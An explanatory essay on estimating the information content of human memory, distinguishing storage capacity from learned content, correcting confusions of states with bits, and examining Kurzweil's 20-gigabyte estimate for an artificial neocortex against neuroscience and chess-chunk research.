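# Estimating the Information Content of Human Memory, and What a Small Figure Implies for an Artificial Neocortex

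## What is being measured, and why a small figure matters

The information content of human memory is how much information a person's brain holds, expressed in bits or bytes. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have been estimating it since the mid-twentieth century. Their figures range from about a hundred megabytes, which the cheapest memory card holds many times over, to several petabytes, which would fill hundreds of large hard disks. Some of this spread comes from uncertainty about the brain, but more of it comes from researchers measuring different things.

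If human memory turned out to be small by computer standards, a machine with human abilities might seem achievable soon. One of the best-known small estimates, by the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil (2012), is 20 billion bytes, which is less than a mid-priced phone can store.

### Neurons, synapses, bits and bytes

Kurzweil's figure concerns the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which supports perception, language and reasoning. An artificial neocortex would be a machine that performs the same functions, whether or not it copies the brain's cells.

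Neurons are brain cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. When a pulse reaches a synapse, the junction between two neurons, it releases chemicals that cross a narrow gap and influence the next neuron. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* gives round numbers for the whole brain: about 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 or more connections, for a total of some 100 trillion synapses. More careful counts put the number of neurons at about 86 billion. Experience changes synapses. When the neurons on both sides of a synapse are active together, the synapse grows stronger, and the small spine that receives the signal grows larger. For this reason, most neuroscientists look for memories in the synapses.

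A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Eight bits make a byte, which is enough for one letter of English text. *How Much Information Is There In the World?* estimates that a printed A4 sheet holds about 5,000 bytes, so a megabyte (a million bytes) is 200 sheets and a gigabyte (a billion) is 200,000. A terabyte is a thousand gigabytes, and a petabyte is a thousand terabytes. Kurzweil's 20 gigabytes would fill four million sheets.

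Bits do not depend on the material that carries them. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* relies on this property when it compares synapses with digital computers. The comparison is legitimate, but even the units are easy to get wrong. *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence* (2015) puts the content of the brain's synapses at 4.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits and converts this to roughly 500 terabytes, but at eight bits to the byte it is about 58 terabytes.

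### Four quantities with one name

"The size of human memory" can mean at least four different quantities, and we can learn little about the others from an estimate of one.

Storage capacity is the most information that a physical memory could hold and give back, so a trace that nothing in the brain can read out does not count. A pad of 200 sheets has a capacity of about a megabyte of text, however much of it is used. Estimates that start from the number of synapses are estimates of storage capacity.

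Learned content is the information a person has actually acquired and kept. An examiner who tests a class a year after a history course can measure it without knowing anything about neurons. The psychologist Thomas Landauer took this approach in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986). He wanted to know only whether human memory amounts to millions, billions, or millions of billions of bits, and he estimated about a billion.

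Model size is the number of bytes needed to store a working program, including its data, that reproduces an ability. A chess program for a phone may take up tens of megabytes and beat nearly everyone who installs it. A grandmaster chooses moves differently, so a grandmaster's knowledge of chess could take up more or less space than the program.

The inherited design is the information in the genome that guides the growth of a brain before it has learned anything, and it comes to less than a gigabyte. Its size doesn't depend on how much a person goes on to learn, and nobody could work out from it what that person has learned.

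Learned content cannot exceed storage capacity, but it can fall far short of it. A person could have 100 terabytes of capacity and 200 megabytes of learned content, just as a disk can be nearly empty. Estimates of the two quantities may therefore differ by a factor of a million and both be right.

Authors still conflate these quantities. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) calculates a storage capacity of 2.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits from the synapses, then cites Landauer in support, crediting him with 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> bits derived from measurements of learning and memory. His actual result from such measurements was ten thousand to a hundred thousand times smaller, and it concerned learned content. An older estimate of 10<sup>20</sup> bits, from John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, belongs to none of the four categories. It counts all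 the nerve impulses that a brain conducts in a lifetime, which is a measure of traffic rather than storage, much like a count of the conversations carried by a telephone line.

### Counting states and counting bits

A second confusion is between the number of bits a memory holds and the number of states it can be in. It produces far larger errors, because there are enormously more states than bits.

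Take three switches, each of them on or off. Together they have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible settings, and they store three bits, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to say which setting is the actual one. A row of *n* switches has 2<sup>*n*</sup> states and stores *n* bits. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely states:

bits = log<sub>2</sub>(number of states)

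The same rule applies to parts with more than two settings. The Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* describes pairs of synapses that differed in size by only about 8 percent, which let the researchers distinguish 26 sizes. The base-2 logarithm of 26 is 4.7, so each synapse could store up to 4.7 bits. Calling this "26 bits" would confuse the number of states with the number of bits, a small error here but a much larger one when there are many more states.

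The most striking case is a figure that Wang, Liu and Wang (2003), in *Discovering the Capacity of Human Memory*, announced as a discovery: the capacity of the human brain is on the order of 10<sup>8432</sup> bits. Their reasoning begins sensibly. Memory, they hold, lies in the connections between neurons, and so a count of the neurons alone will understate it. The exponent 8,432 is what results from asking in how many ways one can choose 1,000 neurons, the partners of a single cell, out of 10<sup>11</sup>:

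(10<sup>11</sup>)<sup>1000</sup> ÷ 1000! ≈ 10<sup>11,000</sup> ÷ 10<sup>2,568</sup> ≈ 10<sup>8,432</sup>

(Dividing by 1000! removes the different orders in which one could list the same thousand partners.) The result, 10<sup>8432</sup>, is the number of possible arrangements, or states. Its base-2 logarithm is 8,432 × 3.32, or about 28,000, so recording which arrangement is the actual one takes about 28,000 bits, or 3,500 bytes, which is less than one printed sheet.

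Those 28,000 bits describe the wiring of one neuron, at 28 bits per connection, not of a whole brain. If each of the 10<sup>11</sup> neurons chose its thousand partners independently, listing all the choices would take 2.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or 350 terabytes. That is unremarkable among estimates based on synapses, but it is too high because a neuron cannot reach every other neuron in the brain. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) lets each synapse originate from any of a million neurons, so identifying its source takes 20 bits.

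The uncorrected figure continued to circulate. Wang and Liu (2003) gave it in a conference paper, *On information and knowledge representation in the brain*, and Wang (2007), in *The OAR Model of Neural Informatics for Internal Knowledge Representation*, repeated it as a rigorous estimate. The press reported the bits as bytes. Dobson (2003), in *Brain beats all computers*, told readers of The Independent that one brain exceeds all the computers ever made, and that the forecasters who expected machines to overtake it were "hopelessly wrong". Techdirt's *Brain Still Has A Bit More Memory Than Computers* (2003) repeated the story a day later. Within hours, one of its readers raised a sound objection that requires no neuroscience: physicists put the storage capacity of the observable universe at around 10<sup>120</sup> bits, and a brain, being part of the universe, can hardly hold more.

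Borresen and O'Brien (2019) make the same error independently in *An Upper Bound on the Number of Discrete States Possible*. They treat the brain as 8.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> neurons that are each on or off, raise 2 to that power, and label the result "bits". They find it far larger than the 2.36 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits that all the world's computers could store, according to a 2011 estimate. But 8.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> switches hold 8.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, about one terabyte. With the usual count of 86 billion neurons, the total drops to about 11 gigabytes.

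Borresen and O'Brien then count the ways in which neurons could fire in synchronized groups, and get a number with about 95 trillion digits. Its logarithm is 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, or 40 terabytes. The world's computers held about seven million times as much. Their final bound is higher only because they put the number of possible groupings into a formula that calls for the number of groups. They say they are seeking a theoretical ceiling, not the number of states a living brain can occupy, but that ceiling still doesn't support their comparison with computer storage.

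### The argument from a small figure

Without the inflated numbers, the remaining estimates are of sizes that engineers deal with every day, and the inference to an artificial neocortex starts from there. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle gave an early and unusually careful version of this inference in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988). He observed that the estimates had been falling, from von Neumann's 10<sup>20</sup> bits to synapse counts of between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup>, with each synapse presumably storing a few bits, and then to Landauer's 10<sup>9</sup> bits. Merkle trusted Landauer's estimate most because Landauer had tested what people actually retained. The brain is highly redundant, Merkle argued, so having a large number of synapses does not show that all of them add to memory.

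Merkle concluded from this that human capabilities were easier to match than people had thought. He wrote that we could build a device with the skills of a human being using little more hardware than existed in 1988, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware".

Without that last clause, the argument has the following form:

1. The neocortex holds *S* bytes.
2. Computers can hold more than *S* bytes.
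3. Therefore an artificial neocortex is feasible.

The conclusion does not follow from the two premises, which show only that a lack of storage will not prevent anyone from building an artificial neocortex. The stronger conclusion requires a further premise, that storage is the binding constraint. A binding constraint is the requirement that currently limits the result, so that relaxing it, and not the others, would bring progress. A bakery with one oven and a full flour store cannot bake more bread by buying more flour, however cheap the flour is, because the oven is its binding constraint.

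The psychologist Paul Reber told Scientific American that capacity is not really the issue when people forget things. If he is right, doubling the number of synapses in a brain would not necessarily reduce forgetting.

Because of the missing premise, a large estimate could rule out an artificial neocortex, but a small one can't show that it is feasible. Enough storage is a necessary condition, so a reliable estimate above what any computer can hold would settle the matter. Dobson's argument had this form and failed because its number was wrong. A small estimate removes only one obstacle. The second premise also doesn't depend on *S* being especially small. *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence* judged even its mistaken 500 terabytes to be within reach of the information technology of 2015, and went on to argue that human-level intelligence needs something more. The advantage of a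 figure in the gigabytes is cost and convenience, since the memory would fit in a single inexpensive machine.

Merkle's proviso is therefore the most important part of his sentence. There is some evidence that organization matters even for storage alone. Medical Xpress (2007) reported on work by Yasser Roudi and Peter Latham, who studied a standard theoretical design, due to the physicist John Hopfield, in which a network of neurons stores each memory as a stable pattern of activity. They found that the number of memories such a network can store is only a few percent of the number of connections per neuron. Since each neuron has at most about 10,000 connections, the limit is about 500 memories, no matter how many neurons the network has. People remember more than 500 things, so the brain must be organized in some other way. Roudi and Latham guessed that it consists of many weakly coupled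 networks, but they had not shown this. Their result shows that we can know how many components a system has and still know almost nothing about how well it performs. However, the result concerns only one design, and it does not show how hard a better one is to find.

Speed could also be the binding constraint. Merkle treated it as a separate question, and in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989) he estimated how many operations the brain performs per second. Thomas Donaldson, whose comments survive in Merkle's newsgroup reply of June 1989, thought he might find reasons to doubt the estimate by a factor of ten, but he called this "trivia" and wanted to know why such an estimate was significant. More recently, *Machine Memory Intelligence* traces the weakness of artificial neural networks to the mechanisms of memory, such as the brain's ability to bring a small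 part of its long-term knowledge into working memory for reasoning. On that view, a machine could have ample room to store everything a person knows and still use that knowledge poorly.

The word "holds" in the first premise raises a further difficulty, which Merkle's article illustrates. Landauer's billion bits are learned content, but the hardware Merkle had in mind would also need room for the program that uses that content, so its storage requirement is a matter of model size. Merkle acknowledged some of the gap, noting that Landauer had left out working memory and had not measured, for example, the rate at which people learn to ride a bicycle. The argument requires *S* to be the amount that the machine must store, and an estimate made by counting synapses, testing recall or counting patterns in the neocortex does not necessarily give that amount.

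## The 20-gigabyte estimate, step by step

Kurzweil published his figure of 20 billion bytes in *How to Create a Mind* (2012). He calculated it by multiplying the number of patterns the neocortex can hold by the number of bytes a computer needs to record each one. Both numbers depend on his account of how the neocortex works, which he calls the pattern recognition theory of mind.

### A hierarchy of recognizers

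According to the theory, the neocortex consists of one small circuit repeated hundreds of millions of times. Each copy is a pattern recognizer, a group of about 100 neurons that learns a single pattern and signals when that pattern appears. Some recognizers respond to simple features such as the crossbar in a capital A, and others to abstract qualities such as irony. They can recognize abstract qualities because they take one another's outputs as inputs. In *How to Make a Mind*, a magazine excerpt from the book, Kurzweil (2013) describes this as an ability, unique to mammals, to represent an arrangement of several elements by a symbol and then use that symbol as an element in a more elaborate arrangement.

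The main evidence for a single repeated circuit is that the neocortex looks much the same everywhere. According to Forte Labs' *A Pattern Recognition Theory of Mind*, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that one basic structure, the cortical column, recurs throughout the neocortex. Kurzweil adds that regions can take on new functions. In people blind from birth, a region that normally picks out edges and shading in images processes language instead, which suggests that the same kind of circuit can do both tasks. Wadhawan (2014), in *Kurzweil's Pattern-Recognition Theory of Mind*, explains that the recognizers have no physical boundaries and are interwoven within a column, so Kurzweil had to calculate their number.

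A recognizer has three parts, which Wadhawan illustrates with the printed word APPLE. The first is its inputs, the lower-level patterns that make up the word: A, P, P, L and E. The APPLE recognizer connects to a recognizer for A, as do the recognizers for all other words with an A in them, and contains no description of the letter. The second part is the name, which is the fiber that carries the recognizer's output. A pulse on that fiber means that the recognizer has detected APPLE. The third part is the set of higher-level patterns to which APPLE belongs, such as familiar phrases that include the word.

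Signals also travel down the hierarchy. Once the APPLE recognizer has received A, P, P and L, it sends a signal that lowers the threshold of the E recognizer, so a smudged E is enough to set it off. Other signals raise the threshold. In Forte Labs' example, a man who knows that his wife is in Europe needs more evidence than usual to recognize her at the grocery store.

In a summary that Wadhawan quotes at length, Kurzweil says each recognizer stores the importance of every input, its expected size and how much that size varies. From these and the incoming signals, the recognizer computes the probability that its pattern is present, so it can respond even when an input is missing. Kurzweil compares the mathematics to hierarchical hidden Markov models, a statistical technique he says he helped pioneer for inferring what produced a series of noisy signals.

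Kurzweil's account of learning is the part of his theory that matters most for a memory estimate. In his view, the neocortex starts out blank and fills up through experience. When no recognizer responds to a pattern, the neocortex stores the pattern as a new one and connects it to the recognizers for its parts. Almost everything a person has learned therefore lies in which recognizers connect to which, so a machine built on the theory would have to store a very long list of connections.

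### Two counts of the patterns

Kurzweil's first count starts from anatomy. He estimates that the human neocortex has about 500,000 cortical columns, each some half a millimeter wide and 2.5 millimeters long, with about 60,000 neurons in each. At 100 neurons to a recognizer, this gives:

500,000 columns × 60,000 neurons = 30 billion neurons

30 billion neurons ÷ 100 = 300 million recognizers

Each recognizer learns one pattern, so there is room for 300 million patterns. Kurzweil believes that people feel this limit. In a 2013 Fortune interview, *Can we reverse engineer the brain*, he said the 300 million recognizers made language, art and science possible, but he called the number very limiting and pointed to how long it takes to read a book or learn a new language. Both examples concern the speed of learning, however, and a shortage of recognizers is only one possible reason why learning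 is slow.

The second count measures what people know in chunks. A chunk is a familiar configuration, such as a word sense or a chess position, that a person handles as one item. Kurzweil puts an expert's core knowledge at about 100,000 chunks. In chess, for example, the computer Deep Blue could analyze 200 million positions per second when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov, according to Forte Labs, put his own rate at less than one per second. He could still compete because he could simultaneously compare the board with all of the roughly 100,000 positions he had mastered.

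The number of chunks is smaller than the number of patterns because of redundancy: the neocortex stores the same thing in many copies and variants. Wadhawan gives the example of a loved one's face, which takes up thousands of recognizers. Some of them hold plain repetitions, but most hold the face in a different light or with a different expression, and this variety helps a person to recognize it under new conditions. Few things are as familiar as that face, and Kurzweil uses an average of 100 copies per chunk:

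100,000 chunks × 100 copies = 10 million patterns

This covers only the expert's own field. Kurzweil raises the number to between 30 and 50 million for wider professional knowledge, and to more than 100 million for common sense, the everyday knowledge that nobody studies for. Forte Labs describes common sense as less organized and more ambiguous than professional knowledge. Adding procedures brings Kurzweil's total to the low hundreds of millions. Brushing one's teeth, for example, is a pattern made of smaller ones, such as picking up the brush and squeezing out the toothpaste, and each of those breaks down into separate movements.

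| Knowledge included so far | Patterns, counting copies | Chunks, at 100 copies each |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's own field | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Wider professional knowledge | 30 to 50 million | 300,000 to 500,000 |
| Common sense | More than 100 million | More than 1 million |
| Procedures | Low hundreds of millions | A few million |

Kurzweil calculated only the first row by multiplication. The later rows are his judgments of how much else a person knows. The final total is still close to the 300 million from anatomy, but how strongly the two counts support each other depends on the round numbers behind them. He uses 300 million for the memory estimate.

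### Seventy-two bytes per pattern

A computer would store each recognizer as a short record made up mostly of addresses, which are numbers that identify locations. The record for APPLE has to show that its first input comes from a recognizer for A, and the simplest way is to number all 300 million recognizers and store that recognizer's number.

The rule for states and bits gives the length of that number, or address. Kanerva (1989), describing ordinary computer memory, notes that a thousand locations need ten-bit addresses. Twenty-eight bits give 268,435,456 addresses, too few for 300 million recognizers, so each address needs 29 bits. Kurzweil allows four bytes, or 32 bits, for each address because computers handle memory most easily in whole bytes.

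He then assumes that an average recognizer has eight inputs and eight downward links. Each input needs an address and a one-byte weight, which can express 256 levels. Each downward link needs only an address.

| Part of the record | Number | Bytes each | Bytes in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses of inputs | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Weights of inputs | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Addresses of downward links | 8 | 4 | 32 |
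| **Total** | | | **72** |

Seventy-two bytes is about one line of typed text. The record has no field for the recognizer's name because the record's address already identifies the recognizer. It also has no list of the higher-level patterns that include the recognizer, because any phrase that includes APPLE, for example, already lists the APPLE recognizer among its inputs.

Kurzweil argues that eight links each way are enough because the large branching trees of connections are shared. In his account, this sharing lets the recognizers for the letter E reach all of the thousands of words that contain it.

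As an invented example, suppose 100 recognizers respond to the letter E and 10,000 respond to words containing it. If every E recognizer had its own link to every word recognizer, there would be 100 × 10,000, or a million, links. But if the 100 E recognizers all feed into a single trunk that branches out to the 10,000 word recognizers, only 100 + 10,000 = 10,100 links are needed. This reduces the average from about 99 links per recognizer to one. The same saving is possible on the way down, because the thousands of word recognizers that predict an E can share one tree leading to the E recognizers. An average of eight therefore allows for a few patterns with enormous numbers of connections, if the neocortex does share them in this way.

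The total follows directly:

300,000,000 recognizers × 72 bytes = 21,600,000,000 bytes, or 2.16 × 10<sup>10</sup>

Kurzweil rounds this to 20 billion. His earlier essay, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, took the brain's memory to be 10<sup>14</sup> values stored at its synapses. The later estimate has 16 links for each of 300 million recognizers, or 4.8 billion links, about 20,000 times fewer. The number fell because Kurzweil changed the unit from the synapse to the recognizer, and the later estimate assigns no separate bytes to the synapses inside each recognizer.

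### The general formula

The same calculation works for other values of each factor:

*M* = *N* × *f* × (2*a* + *w*)

Here *M* is the memory in bytes, *N* the number of recognizers, *f* the number of links each recognizer has in each direction, *a* the bytes in an address and *w* the bytes in a weight. The formula uses 2*a* because input and output links both need addresses, but it counts *w* once because only inputs have weights. With Kurzweil's values, *f* × (2*a* + *w*) is 8 × (8 + 1), which gives the 72 bytes.

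Memory grows in direct proportion to the number of links, so 16 each way instead of eight would double it. Using two bytes for each weight instead of one would raise the total by only a ninth, to 24 billion bytes, because addresses take up 64 of the 72 bytes in each record. Storing each address in exactly 29 bits, instead of rounding up to whole bytes, would make even less difference, shrinking a record to 66 bytes and the total to 19.8 billion.

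The number of recognizers affects the total directly and, more weakly, through the length of the addresses. Kurzweil expects people to extend their neocortex with recognizers in remote data centers, first to a billion, then to tens of billions and eventually to a trillion. A billion recognizers can still use four-byte addresses and need 72 gigabytes. Ten billion need 34-bit addresses, which take up five bytes each. This lengthens each record to 88 bytes, for a total of 880 gigabytes. Five-byte addresses are just enough for a trillion recognizers, which need 88 terabytes. These figures assume eight links each way, although a larger hierarchy might well need more.

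### Kurzweil's conclusion about memory

Kurzweil concluded that memory was no longer an obstacle. In a question-and-answer piece on the website of *How to Create a Mind*, he described 20 billion bytes as "a number we can readily achieve today in personal computers." He meant main memory, which a processor can reach quickly, not disk space. He thought computers were further along in memory than in speed, where he estimated that 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second were needed. *A conversation on creating a mind* (Kurzweil, 2022) republished the piece a decade later with the same 20-billion-byte figure.

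A reviewer of the book wrote on the website Fourmilab in 2014 that emulating the brain neuron by neuron might seem impossibly daunting, but that one could think about building 300 million nearly identical recognizers, because industry had become very good at making lots of tiny identical things.

Kurzweil thought an artificial neocortex would also need redundancy, because copies and variants make recognition more reliable. He wanted rules to limit it, so that very common low-level patterns would not use up too much memory. Such rules could make the machine much smaller, since at an average of 100 copies per chunk, 99 of every 100 records are copies or variants of something already stored.

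Kurzweil did not claim that enough memory would produce a mind. In the same piece, the first reason he gave for why AI programs did not yet match people was slow hardware. The second was that programs could not build the hierarchy for themselves as the brain does, because most hierarchical hidden Markov models had relatively fixed connections. The third was a lack of education. He wrote that even a perfect copy of the neocortex with all 300 million recognizers "wouldn't do anything useful without an education."

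His formula is consistent with that, because it counts the space for links whether or not the machine has learned anything. A machine that set aside all 300 million records at the start would need 21.6 billion bytes both on its first day and after years of reading. Only the addresses and weights would change. To speed up learning, Kurzweil proposed starting with networks that had already learned to recognize speech, printed characters and the structures of language. The system would then read the same documents repeatedly, mastering roughly one more level of the hierarchy each time.

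## Checking the number of patterns

Of all the numbers behind Kurzweil's two counts, one from anatomy and one from chunks, researchers have directly counted only the neurons.

### How many neurons the cortex has

*The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review article, gives the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex as 16 billion, or 19 percent of the 86 billion in the whole brain. At 100 neurons per recognizer, that makes 160 million recognizers, just over half of Kurzweil's number. Both neuron counts come from a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues, who turned brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei of neurons and counted them in samples.

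Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the figure of 86 billion neurons is an average over the brains of four men. With so few brains, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true average runs from 73 to 99 billion. Another group applied the same method to five elderly women and got an interval of 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. If the cortex always has 19 percent of the total, the lowest and highest of these limits correspond to 12 and 19 billion cortical neurons, or 120 and 190 million recognizers. Goriely also notes that the stain does not mark every type of neuron equally well.

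Neuron counts for the cortex alone vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and individual counts from 7.2 to 32 billion. The averages give 102 to 210 million recognizers, and the individual counts give 72 to 320 million. Kurzweil's figure of 30 billion neurons is therefore possible for an unusual person but too high for a typical one.

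Kurzweil's error is in the number of neurons per column. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* cites a scanning study of 486 people whose cortical surface areas ranged from 135,000 to 190,000 square millimeters. That area would hold 540,000 to 760,000 square columns half a millimeter wide, so his figure of 500,000 is, if anything, low. But his 60,000 neurons per column implies about 96,000 per cubic millimeter. The same study found 350,000 to 550,000 cubic millimeters of gray matter, in which 16 billion neurons would average only 29,000 to 46,000 per cubic millimeter.

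### Whether the cortex has a repeating unit

To get from a number of neurons to a number of patterns, Kurzweil needs a repeating unit, and the best-known candidate is Mountcastle's cortical column. In the mid-1950s, Mountcastle lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch and found that neurons above and below one another responded to the same kind of stimulus. The response changed abruptly about every half millimeter across the surface. Other researchers found columns elsewhere, and according to *The life of the cortical column*, the column came to be seen as an "elementary unit of organization" of the entire cortex.

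*Columnar connectome* defends the idea by citing a large literature, especially on vision in monkeys, which reports that the tens of thousands of neurons in a column share a preference and respond together to a single stimulus. In *The cortical column*, however, Horton and Adams (2005) reviewed fifty years of research and came to the "disappointing realization" that the column may have no function.

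Haueis and Margulies (2026) explain in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* why seven decades of work have not settled the matter. Anatomists cannot find edges between columns. Mountcastle tried to solve this by proposing much thinner minicolumns, whose neurons would connect mainly with one another. But later tracing showed that 90 percent of the synapses connect with neurons more than 100 micrometers from the minicolumn. Many areas are also not columnar. In the primary auditory cortex, for example, maps of sound features often occupy only some of the six layers.

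The strongest evidence against columns having a function comes from comparing animals. Rats and squirrels, like cats, have neurons that respond selectively to the orientation of a line, but theirs aren't grouped into columns as a cat's are. About 30 percent of the squirrel monkeys examined lacked the columns that separate input from the left and right eyes. Others had them in only part of the primary visual cortex, and their vision was intact. If an animal can see equally well with or without columns, they are unlikely to be the units that process vision.

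This criticism is less serious for Kurzweil's count than it may seem, because he used columns only to arrive at a number of neurons, and his recognizers have no physical boundaries. He could give up columns and keep the idea that the same wiring recurs everywhere. Some neuroscientists hold this view and call the wiring the "canonical microcircuit", a description of how the types of neuron in each layer typically connect. Haueis and Margulies consider it an open question whether this wiring is the same in all mammals. But even if it is, the canonical microcircuit has no specified size. Its supporters think of it as continuous, with the brain recruiting different neurons from it at different moments, so it has no separate units to count.

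Perin, Berger and Markram (2011) provide better support for a countable unit in *A synaptic organizing principle for cortical neuronal groups*. They recorded from groups of pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the neocortex, and found the connections among them surprisingly predictable. They report clusters of a few dozen neurons each. Neurons in the same cluster typically lie more than 100 micrometers apart, and the clusters are interlaced, much as Kurzweil imagined his recognizers.

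A later paper, *Computing the size and number of neuronal clusters in local circuits* (Perin, Telefont and Markram, 2013), gives the rule behind the clusters, which is that two neurons are more likely to be connected the more neighbors they share. The researchers used this rule to build simulated networks of up to 5,832 neurons, varying how densely the cells were packed and how far their branches reached. Clusters grew as density and reach increased, but leveled off at just under 50 neurons. At 50 neurons each, a cortex of 16 billion neurons would contain 320 million clusters. Kurzweil's total would then be nearly right, because his figures for the number of neurons and the size of the unit would both be roughly double the correct ones, and the two errors would cancel.

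These clusters probably do not store what a person learns. They look alike in animals that have had different experiences, and the connections inside them are, on average, already at full strength, so learning could do little to strengthen them. Perin and colleagues therefore suggest that the clusters are innate, and that memories consist of combinations of them. This is speculation, and the main recordings came from young rats. But if it is right, there can be far more patterns than clusters, because the same clusters can be combined in many ways, as letters are in words.

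Researchers can now also reconstruct the wiring of a piece of cortex from microscope images. Neuroscience News describes a project that recorded the activity of neurons, then traced the synapses between them, and reported some of the first anatomical evidence for a modular architecture in a cortical network. This gives some support to the idea of repeating groups, but evidence from one network does not show how many neurons a module has elsewhere, or whether each module learns a single pattern.

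### How many patterns a group of neurons can hold

Even if 100 neurons were a reliable unit, one pattern per unit would still be an assumption. A single neuron might recognize many patterns, and different patterns might share neurons.

Jeff Hawkins and Subutai Ahmad argued in 2016 that one neuron can recognize hundreds of patterns. A neuron receives most of its inputs on dendrites, which are branching fibers with thousands of synapses. In their model, a small set of synapses close together on one branch can respond to its own combination of active neurons, independently of the other branches. A hundred such neurons could detect tens of thousands of combinations. Many of these could be different cues for the same thing, so they may represent fewer things that a person knows.

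The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, in *Memorization and Association on a Realistic Neural Model*, represents each item in memory by a set of neurons. The brain recognizes the item when nearly all of the set fires, and does not recognize it when half or fewer do. If no neuron belongs to more than one set, then *n* neurons in sets of *r* can represent at most

*n* ÷ *r* items.

Kurzweil's first count is this formula with *r* = 100. Valiant's model gives a reason to prefer much larger sets. It makes a new item out of two existing ones by using whichever neurons happen to receive enough connections from both. The number of neurons that qualify is random, with a typical deviation equal to the square root of *r*. That is 10 percent for a set of 100 neurons but only 1 percent for a set of 10,000, and the deviations accumulate as the brain builds items out of items. But if sets of 10,000 don't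 overlap, a cortex of 16 billion neurons has room for only 1.6 million items.

The wiring could reduce this further. Let *d* be the number of neurons from which each neuron receives connections, and *k* the number that must fire together to make it fire. Valiant finds that *kn* exceeds *rd* by at most a small constant factor. Dividing both by *rk* shows that the number of items, *n* ÷ *r*, is at least *d* ÷ *k* and at most a few times as large. Valiant uses an estimate of 24,000 to 80,000 synapses per human cortical neuron. With *d* = 50,000 and *k* = 10, the limit is between 5,000 and perhaps a few tens of thousands of items, about enough for an adult's vocabulary and little else. This limit does not depend on the total number of neurons, so a larger cortex would not raise it. The result assumes random wiring throughout, whereas the real cortex has many areas with different connections.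 Still, it shows how far the count can fall below 300 million when each neuron serves only one item.

Sharing neurons between items raises the limit. Six neurons in separate pairs can represent three items, but if the pairs may overlap, there are 15 possible pairs, and each neuron belongs to five of them. In general, if each neuron belongs to *m* sets, the number of items is

*n* × *m* ÷ *r*.

For the six neurons this is 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15. For the cortex, suppose that each neuron belongs to 200 sets of 10,000 neurons:

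16 billion × 200 ÷ 10,000 = 320 million items

With sets of 1,000, the result would be 3.2 billion.

Nobody has measured *m*. It cannot grow without limit, because items that share neurons interfere. If neurons 1 and 2 represent a dog and neurons 3 and 4 represent a cat, seeing both animals also activates the pair 1 and 3, which may represent something else. Using more neurons per item reduces the problem, because two items can then share some neurons without either one activating more than half of the other's.

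| Assumptions | Patterns |
|---|---|
| 30 billion neurons, separate groups of 100 (Kurzweil) | 300 million |
| 16 billion neurons, separate groups of 100 | 160 million |
| 16 billion neurons, separate groups of 50 | 320 million |
| 16 billion neurons, separate sets of 10,000 | 1.6 million |
| 16 billion neurons, sets of 10,000, each neuron in 200 sets | 320 million |
| 16 billion neurons, sets of 1,000, each neuron in 200 sets | 3.2 billion |

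The choice between these ways of using the neurons changes the result by a factor of 2,000, compared with a factor of about two from correcting the number of neurons.

### Where the 100,000 chunks come from

Kurzweil's second count starts with an expert's 100,000 chunks, a number with a long history in chess research. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed a board to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds, then asked them to reconstruct it. For positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others. His advantage therefore came from recognizing familiar arrangements rather than from a better general memory.

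Chase and Simon timed the pauses between pieces to find out where one chunk ended and the next began. In a second task, the players copied a board that stayed in view, and they rarely took more than two seconds between pieces placed after a single glance. Chase and Simon therefore treated a longer pause in the memory task as a boundary between chunks. They reasoned that a master who remembers 20 or more pieces, but has room for only about five chunks in short-term memory, must have four or five pieces in each chunk.

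This method measures the size of chunks but cannot show how many a master has accumulated. According to Gobet's *Chunks*, Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin used computer simulations and mathematical extrapolation to estimate how many chunks a program would need to remember positions as well as a master. Their estimate became famous as 50,000, but *Expert Chess Memory* gives the actual range as 10,000 to 100,000, which puts Kurzweil's figure at the top.

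Gobet and Simon needed more patterns in a later simulation, reported in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*. They tested 20 players with viewing times from one second to a minute and compared them with CHREST, a program that learns chunks by scanning thousands of positions from masters' games. They let it learn until its recall after five seconds roughly matched that of each group of players, which took 500 chunks for strong amateurs, 10,000 for experts (the level just below master) and 300,000 for masters. Even the largest version did slightly worse than the human masters. They acknowledged that they had no strong independent evidence of how many chunks masters have, and that the true number could be higher.

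Recall is a poor guide to the number of chunks because it rises slowly as chunks are added. In the curves Gobet and Simon fitted to the program's results, increasing the chunks from 10,000 to 300,000 raised recall after one second from 44 to 55 percent, so an error of a few percentage points in recall could change the estimated number of chunks severalfold.

The result also depends on what a chunk can contain. CHREST turns some common chunks into templates, which hold about a dozen pieces and have open slots for details that vary from game to game. Switching off the slots reduced recall after ten seconds from 84 to 64.5 percent, although the program still had all 300,000 chunks. A program with richer templates might match the masters with fewer chunks.

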